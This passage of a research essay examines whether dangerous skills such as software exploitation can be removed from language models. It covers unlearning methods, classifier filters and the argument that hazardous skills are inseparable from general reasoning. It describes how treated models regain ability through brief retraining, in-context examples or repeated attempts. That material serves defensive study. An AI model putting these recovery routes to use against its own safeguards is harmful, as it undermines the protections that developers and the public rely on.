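A developer could also try to weaken the skill after training. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, introduced LIRA, which changes how a model interprets a request instead of training it to give a different answer. They tested it on offensive security questions alongside ordinary computing questions, a closer comparison than most unlearning studies make.

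For unlearning, LIRA uses a classifier that reads the numbers a model produces partway through processing a question and estimates whether the question is on the forbidden subject. Easley and Farquhar then retrained some of the model's middle layers to minimise

loss = mean over forbidden questions of c(g(m))

where m is a question, g(m) is the model's internal representation of it, and c is the classifier's estimated probability that it belongs to the forbidden subject. Another term in the loss penalises changes in the model's answers to permitted questions. After each round they trained the classifier again, so that it could look for any remaining signs of the subject. If the method works, the later layers receive a representation that looks much like that of a harmless question, and can't tell what the user wanted.

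The forbidden questions came from the cybersecurity part of the multiple-choice test WMDP. LIRA lowered accuracy on them by 21.2 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Performance on the computing questions was almost unchanged, and neither model's MMLU score fell. The older method RMU lowered accuracy about as much, but models treated with it often gave answers containing nonsense strings. LIRA-treated models became much less likely than RMU-treated models to produce the correct written answers, so LIRA seems to have had a deeper effect despite the similar multiple-choice scores.

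The experiment is better evidence about a model's knowledge of attacks than about its ability to exploit software. A model can fail questions about attacks and still work out how to attack a program whose code it can read. The retained questions are also too easy a comparison, because most general computing has little to do with security. A harder test would give the model a flawed program and ask it to repair the flaw in one condition and exploit it in another. The two requests share the code, the vocabulary and most of the reasoning. If LIRA gave them similar representations inside the model, it could block the repair or allow the exploit.

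Easley and Farquhar write that their method may only have made the knowledge "inexpressible" without removing it, and that it doesn't stop an attacker who can retrain the model. By the definitions used for other methods, this may be suppression. They set a target range for accuracy based on how many of the questions a well-behaved model should still answer, rather than trying to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. This is sensible because some questions about attacks are ordinary material for a security course.

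### Filters and the cost to defenders

What ordinary users get from Claude depends heavily on filters, which Anthropic can adjust without retraining the model. When Anthropic switched on the filters for Opus 4.8, the model's rate of full exploits on the Firefox test fell from 8.8% to zero. But its CyberGym score also fell, from 78.8% to 1.0%, so on that test the filters almost completely blocked finding vulnerabilities. Their effect was much less selective than the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

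For Opus 5, Anthropic tried to separate attack from defence more precisely. One classifier reads the model's internal numbers and passes suspicious conversations to a second, which determines whether to block them. Users may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run, on the grounds that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. SecurityWeek lists penetration testing and writing exploits among the blocked uses. The distinction depends on what the user has access to rather than on what the model can do. It is imperfect because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and a company may need to check a compiled program that it bought from someone else.

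Defenders can object that this restricts work they need to do. Penetration testers have to carry out attacks, and someone who repairs a flaw may want to test the repair with an exploit. A working exploit can also persuade a busy maintainer that a report is worth attention. In a post on finding previously unknown flaws, Anthropic said that it brought in outside researchers to confirm findings and help write repairs as the number of findings grew. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. If finding flaws is no longer the slow part, a model that finds them quickly but can't show which ones matter may add to a maintainer's backlog.

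The objection is weaker for routine repairs, because showing that a program crashes is often enough reason to fix it, even if nobody has built a full attack. Opus 5 can still demonstrate crashes, and its coding results suggest that it can write repairs too. But none of the five cyber tests that Anthropic ran on it scores repairs, so the claim that it keeps its defensive skill rests mostly on general programming tests and on how well it finds flaws.

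Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets professional defenders apply to have the blocks lifted for work such as vulnerability research, and lets companies apply for permission to do penetration testing. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), Anthropic recommended the programme to defenders when it published the work of its internal research model, and said that the programme covered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports several tiers of access.

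Verifying users solves the problem more easily for a filter than for a weakened model. Anthropic can switch off a filter for an approved penetration tester, but a tester who needs a skill that Opus 5 lacks has to use a different model, so access to the Mythos models matters. Li and colleagues proposed a very similar arrangement for unlearned models.

Having a weaker model answer blocked requests can also make a filter less frustrating. Help Net Security reports that when the filter on Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A defender whose harmless request is blocked by mistake may still get useful help, while an attacker gets an answer from a model that rarely completes an exploit. Fable 5.2 also had about 60% fewer blocks on cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

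Some defenders can benefit without direct access to a strong model. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks repairs, even if they are outside the verification programme. The company also offers free scans to open-source projects. These services suit small teams that would struggle with an application process, but they don't replace a penetration tester who has to decide what to attack next.

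All of these arrangements require Anthropic to keep training and running a model that is good at exploitation. Weakening Opus 5 limits what ordinary users can do with it, but does not protect against theft of a Mythos model's weights or misuse of a Mythos model by an approved user.

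## The objection that dangerous skills cannot be separated from general reasoning

Anthropic's Opus 5 found software flaws about as well as Mythos 5 on one test but turned fewer of them into working attacks, so one part of a dangerous skill can lag behind the rest. Critics of unlearning doubt that a developer could widen such a gap very far. In their view, a model that is good at ordinary science or programming will also be good at the dangerous kind, because both draw on the same abilities. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

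1. A hazardous skill consists of general abilities.
2. Legitimate work needs the same abilities.
3. A model that has the parts can combine them.
4. So removing the skill either fails or ruins the model.

A model can rebuild a dangerous skill from its general abilities, so developers would have to remove those abilities too, which would leave the model of little use for legitimate work.

Barez and colleagues make perhaps the fullest published case for this view. They describe knowledge as fairly local, like a single fact or pattern, and capabilities as the product of many pieces of knowledge working together, sometimes from different fields, so they expect a capability to involve more of a model's weights. In their ranking, the effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge that many documents taught, and then knowledge that is dangerous only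 in some contexts. Capabilities are the hardest because they are so difficult to trace to particular examples. They conclude that unlearning is promising for deleting data, such as personal information, but that developers need other ways of controlling capabilities. Their paper is a survey with arguments and reports no experiments of its own.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions the assumption that developers can single out a dual-use topic such as synthetic biology for removal. Some critics go further, arguing that unlearning can't remove dangerous capabilities without also removing harmless ones, since nearly every capability has both harmful and harmless uses. They tend to make an exception for isolated facts, such as private data.

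Some critics claim that nobody can separate any dangerous skill from general reasoning. Others make the weaker claim that separation always has a drawback, because the model either loses a useful ability or keeps some of the dangerous one. Removal could still be worth attempting if only the weaker claim is true and the drawback is small.

### Whether a dangerous skill has parts of its own

Troubleshooting fits the first premise well, since comparing a result with a control and ruling out causes are useful in any laboratory. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately makes a model more useful to both honest and malicious users.

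The usual reply is that skills also depend on information, which a developer may be able to remove. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax. Writing a recursive function, one that calls itself, requires knowing a pattern that a model would probably struggle to invent. A model without this information might reason as well as before and still be unable to program. The experiments by Kum and colleagues fit this reply. Deleting a small set of weights reduced coding scores to zero, although one model also lost most of its mathematical ability.

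For troubleshooting, the equivalent information would be the unusual causes of failure in a particular kind of work and the signs that distinguish them. A model that had lost this information would still rule out causes sensibly, but the real cause might not be among those it considered.

If few people have written these causes down, a user can't supply them as easily as Python's syntax, but the model is also less likely to have learned them.

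Another reply is that human experts are often poor at each other's work. A car mechanic and a paediatrician both rule out causes one at a time, but neither could do the other's job, even with a textbook to hand. Tests of mental ability show a similar but weaker pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a varied set of tests, which leaves a good deal to narrower abilities. These tests don't measure professional skill, so they are only loosely relevant. A language model also differs from the mechanic because it has already been trained on the paediatrics textbooks, so after a narrow removal it would be more like a paediatrician who had missed a few lectures.

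### What legitimate work needs

Barez and colleagues warn that removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots. A model that has lost its knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect them in the programs it writes for users.

However, two kinds of work can rely on mostly the same abilities without sharing all of them. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried to remove only what harmless work doesn't use. Ronchetti accepts much of the objection, agreeing that dangerous and harmless requests share vocabulary, that models process them similarly in their early and middle layers, and that single neurons serve several concepts. The differences appear mainly in the later layers.

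The method starts with harmless questions that closely resemble dangerous ones, such as how to check that a security patch works. It records the numbers that enter certain late layers and finds the main directions along which they lie. If the columns of V are these directions, then

P = I − VVᵀ

removes the part of any list of numbers that lies along them (I is the identity matrix, which on its own changes nothing). Ronchetti then trains the model in reverse on dangerous text, but passes every input through P before the new weights act on it. For a list of numbers h that lies wholly along the harmless directions,

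ΔW P h = 0

where ΔW is the change to the weights, so the layer responds to h exactly as it did before. On average, 8% of the available directions covered 95% of the variation in the harmless questions, which left plenty of room for changes.

In Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with the dangerous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every matched harmless question correctly. In Gemma-3-4B, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

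The Qwen result is some evidence against the strong claim. The method hardly affects anything along the harmless directions, so whatever the model lost must have depended on something outside them. But that could have been the model's detection of dangerous requests rather than part of a skill. Compliance measures whether a model follows a request, and a model can refuse a task it is able to do.

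Another test suggests that much of the ability remained. When Ronchetti put one legitimate scientific example before the request, the treated Qwen model complied 15.8% of the time, nearly as often as the untreated model did without an example (17.9%). The treated models resisted 100 steps of retraining, while a version without the projection recovered half of what it had lost within 30 steps. But an attacker could easily train for longer. The perfect score on harmless questions suggests that the questions were easy, and harder ones might have revealed some damage.

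### Rebuilding a skill from its parts

The third premise has a logical version. Suppose A and B together imply C, and a developer wants a model to forget C. For example, A might be that repeated thawing damages a certain enzyme, B that a tube of the enzyme has thawed a dozen times, and C that the enzyme in that tube has probably stopped working. Deleting only C achieves nothing if the model can still infer it from A and B.

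The developer could delete A or B, but honest users need those too. Disabling the model's ability to draw inferences would ruin the model. The remaining option is to make it fail only at this inference. Critics expect such an exception to be fragile, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules and a rule with an exception is more complicated. Troubleshooting is harder still, because B usually comes from the user, and the developer cannot delete what users report about their own freezers.

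Barez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software, where a model might reconstruct an attack from basic programming concepts. They also suggest that removing one route to a harmful result may lead a model to another that is harder to detect. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments give the premise some support, since the most advanced models needed very little training to fill a gap in their knowledge.

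A model that has the parts of a skill won't necessarily combine them. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested often failed to, but a one-sentence hint could correct them, so this failure is not much of a barrier.

A more promising reply is that inferring C is harder than recalling it. A model that no longer stores C may need several steps of written reasoning to recover it, and it can make a mistake at each step. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also monitor the reasoning and intervene. That safeguard is unavailable for open-weight models, which anyone can run without monitoring. Removal will also become less effective as models get better at inference, because they will be able to work out more of what a developer removes.

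Unlearning may also damage the ability to combine ideas. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* includes questions that give an assertion and a reason. The model must judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the assertion. After unlearning, the models often judged both statements correctly but failed to work out whether the reason explained the assertion.

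If a developer could cause this deliberately, and only for dangerous subjects, it would be close to removing a skill. The model would know that thawing damages the enzyme and that the tube had thawed many times, but wouldn't connect the two. However, the researchers noticed this by reading the answers and give no separate figure for it. Judging the link may also be the hardest part of the question, so any disturbance to the model would affect it first. If the damage extends to subjects the developer wanted to keep, it supports the objection.

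### How closely hazard scores follow general ability

If hazardous skills consist of general abilities, models that are better in general should also score higher on hazard tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for hazardous knowledge. The title is their word for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, ranging from common sense to mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighting of the tests that captured as much of the variation between models as possible, and calculated

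capability score = Σ<sub>j</sub> (weight of test j × model's score on test j)

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation. The researchers ranked the models by this number and by WMDP score, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They repeated the comparison using the amount of training compute instead of this number.

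| Part of WMDP | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(The published figures are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that a higher score would mean a safer model.)

These correlations are about as high as we would expect for an ordinary general test, so by this measure WMDP looks like a test of general ability. If one number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in 12 tests, its typical correlation with each is about √0.708, or 0.84.

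This correlation is good evidence that hazardous knowledge grows with general ability when nobody tries to prevent it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when somebody does. Taller people tend to weigh more, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter. RMU lowered WMDP scores far more than scores on general benchmarks. Because WMDP mostly tests facts, the correlation is also weak evidence about skills.

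The range of models also makes the correlations look stronger. The smallest had half a billion weights and others had at least 70 billion, so the strongest would probably have beaten the weakest on any test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, warns of the same effect when comparing models released years apart.

Newer analyses cover general tests rather than hazard tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model's results in one category predict its results in another almost as well as they predict its other results in the same category.

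Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for this pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Removing a skill would be close to impossible in a deep world, but in a contingent world a developer could prevent a skill from improving by not working on it, as Anthropic tried to do with exploitation.

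The analysis found that a single component captured about half the variation between models. A second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. It distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at tasks that require acting on a computer and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it matches what Anthropic has chosen to work on.

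Krakauer studied how the pattern has changed over time, using four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, which would favour removal, but with only four models a figure like 64% could arise by chance. Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

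Psychologists have argued about the same issue for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that people's scores on different tests correlate because of a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. The correlations fit both accounts. If Thomson's holds for language models, a dangerous skill could share most of its component abilities with harmless work and still have a few of its own.

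Results from individual models offer a few more hints. Meta found that two models built for programming scored about 65% on WMDP's chemistry questions, while two general models scored 73.3% and 76.5%. The margins of error are about 4.5 points either way, and the models differ in more than their purpose. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as Nova 1.0 Pro, but consistently beat the baseline on tests that depend more on procedure. Hazardous knowledge and procedural skill therefore don't always improve together, though WMDP scores above 80% may have little room to rise.

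### Whether removal must fail or ruin the model

The strong claim should be easy to refute, since a single clean separation would disprove it. RMU removed economics from a model with little damage to econometrics, and several methods have removed coding or arithmetic while leaving most other abilities intact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* covers subjects closer to the dangerous ones, describing an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed the corresponding ability, and the model then resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data.

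Defenders of the strong claim can answer that none of these experiments removed a dangerous skill. Economics and virology are subjects, not skills, and arithmetic is much simpler than troubleshooting. A model with 800 million weights was probably never able to troubleshoot an experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats RMU's lower WMDP scores as only a proxy. The evidence refutes the strong claim for knowledge of some subjects and for simple skills, but does not settle whether the claim holds for a skill such as diagnosis.

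The weak claim has much better support. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* contains examples of both outcomes that the objection predicts. The researchers wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same scientific claims and used only one set for unlearning. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after, for two combinations of model, method and subject:

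| Questions | OLMo, computer science | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Used for unlearning | 94.2 → 58.2 | 71.9 → 26.7 |
| Reworded, about the same claims | 89.2 → 88.2 | 56.5 → 15.4 |
| Other content of the same papers | 83.5 → 72.0 | 82.7 → 94.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.8 → 56.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |

Unlearning failed on OLMo, which could still answer nearly all the reworded questions and lost more on other content of the same papers than on the claims it was supposed to forget. Part of that loss may be due to phrasing, since a more lenient measure fell by only two points. Unlearning did make Llama worse at the reworded questions, but its general knowledge score also fell by more than 17 points. Llama improved on other content of the papers, probably because the method also trained it to retain such material.

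These are two of the starker results. With many other combinations, the models suffered little general damage but also forgot little beyond the questions used for unlearning. The experiment concerned claims rather than skills, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion weights. But scientific claims are connected in much the same way as the parts of a skill, so it seems reasonable to expect a similar or perhaps worse trade-off for skills.

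Removing a skill would also harm some users more than others. Most chatbot users never need to diagnose a failed virology experiment, so they would lose very little if the chatbot became bad at this. Virologists would lose a lot, unless they had access to a version that kept the skill. The objection is therefore strongest against removing a skill from every version of a model.

### A toy model

A simple calculation shows what decides whether a skill is separable. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a harmful task takes eight steps. Six are general, such as reading a protocol or comparing a result with a control, and the model gets each of them right 95% of the time. The other two are special to the task, and the model gets each of those right 90% of the time. If the task succeeds only when every step does, and the steps are independent, then

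chance of success = 0.95<sup>6</sup> × 0.90<sup>2</sup> ≈ 60%

A harmless task needs the same six general steps and one special step of its own, also at 90%. Its chance of success is 0.95<sup>6</sup> × 0.90, or about 66%. The table shows what different changes to the model would do:

| Change | Harmful task | Harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 66% |
| Harmful task's special steps cut to 30% | 7% | 66% |
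| The same, but the model can re-derive those steps, raising them to 60% | 26% | 66% |
| General steps cut to 70% | 10% | 11% |

Removing the special steps makes the harmful task fail nearly every time and leaves the harmless one unaffected. If the model can often re-derive what it lost, the harmful task succeeds four times as often as it otherwise would, but still less than half as often as before the removal. In the last row, the developer can only weaken the general steps. Weakening them enough that the harmful task rarely succeeds makes the harmless one succeed almost as rarely, which is consistent with the objection.

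Separating the two tasks therefore depends on the harmful one having special steps that the model cannot re-derive. To defend the strong claim, critics have to show that the harmful task has no special steps or that a model can always re-derive them. General abilities make up most of the task here, but that does not establish either point.

If the special steps need only facts that a user can look up and supply, the chance of success returns to about 60%. A vaccine laboratory that works with the same virus might also need one of the two special steps in place of an ordinary one, which would reduce its chance of success from 66% to 22%. Critics worry about this harm to legitimate work, but it affects a few closely related tasks rather than everything the model does.

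Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Removing the same proportion of a skill would therefore protect less against software attacks, which are quick to repeat and check, than against misuse of biology.

Better general abilities alone would make little difference. Raising the success rate on each of the six general steps from 95% to 99% increases the treated model's overall chance of success only from 7% to 8%, while raising the rate on each special step from 30% to 60% quadruples it. But a more capable model would probably improve at both kinds of step, so a developer would have to repeat the re-derivation check with each new model.

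The steps of a real task are not independent. A model may notice an early mistake and correct it, which would raise the chance of success, or one misunderstanding may spoil several later steps. Testers could still estimate the important quantities by asking experts to divide a safe stand-in for the task into steps and scoring the model on each one. They could then score the treated model on the special steps twice, first requiring an immediate answer and then allowing plenty of reasoning. If the second score is much higher, the model is probably re-deriving what the developer removed.
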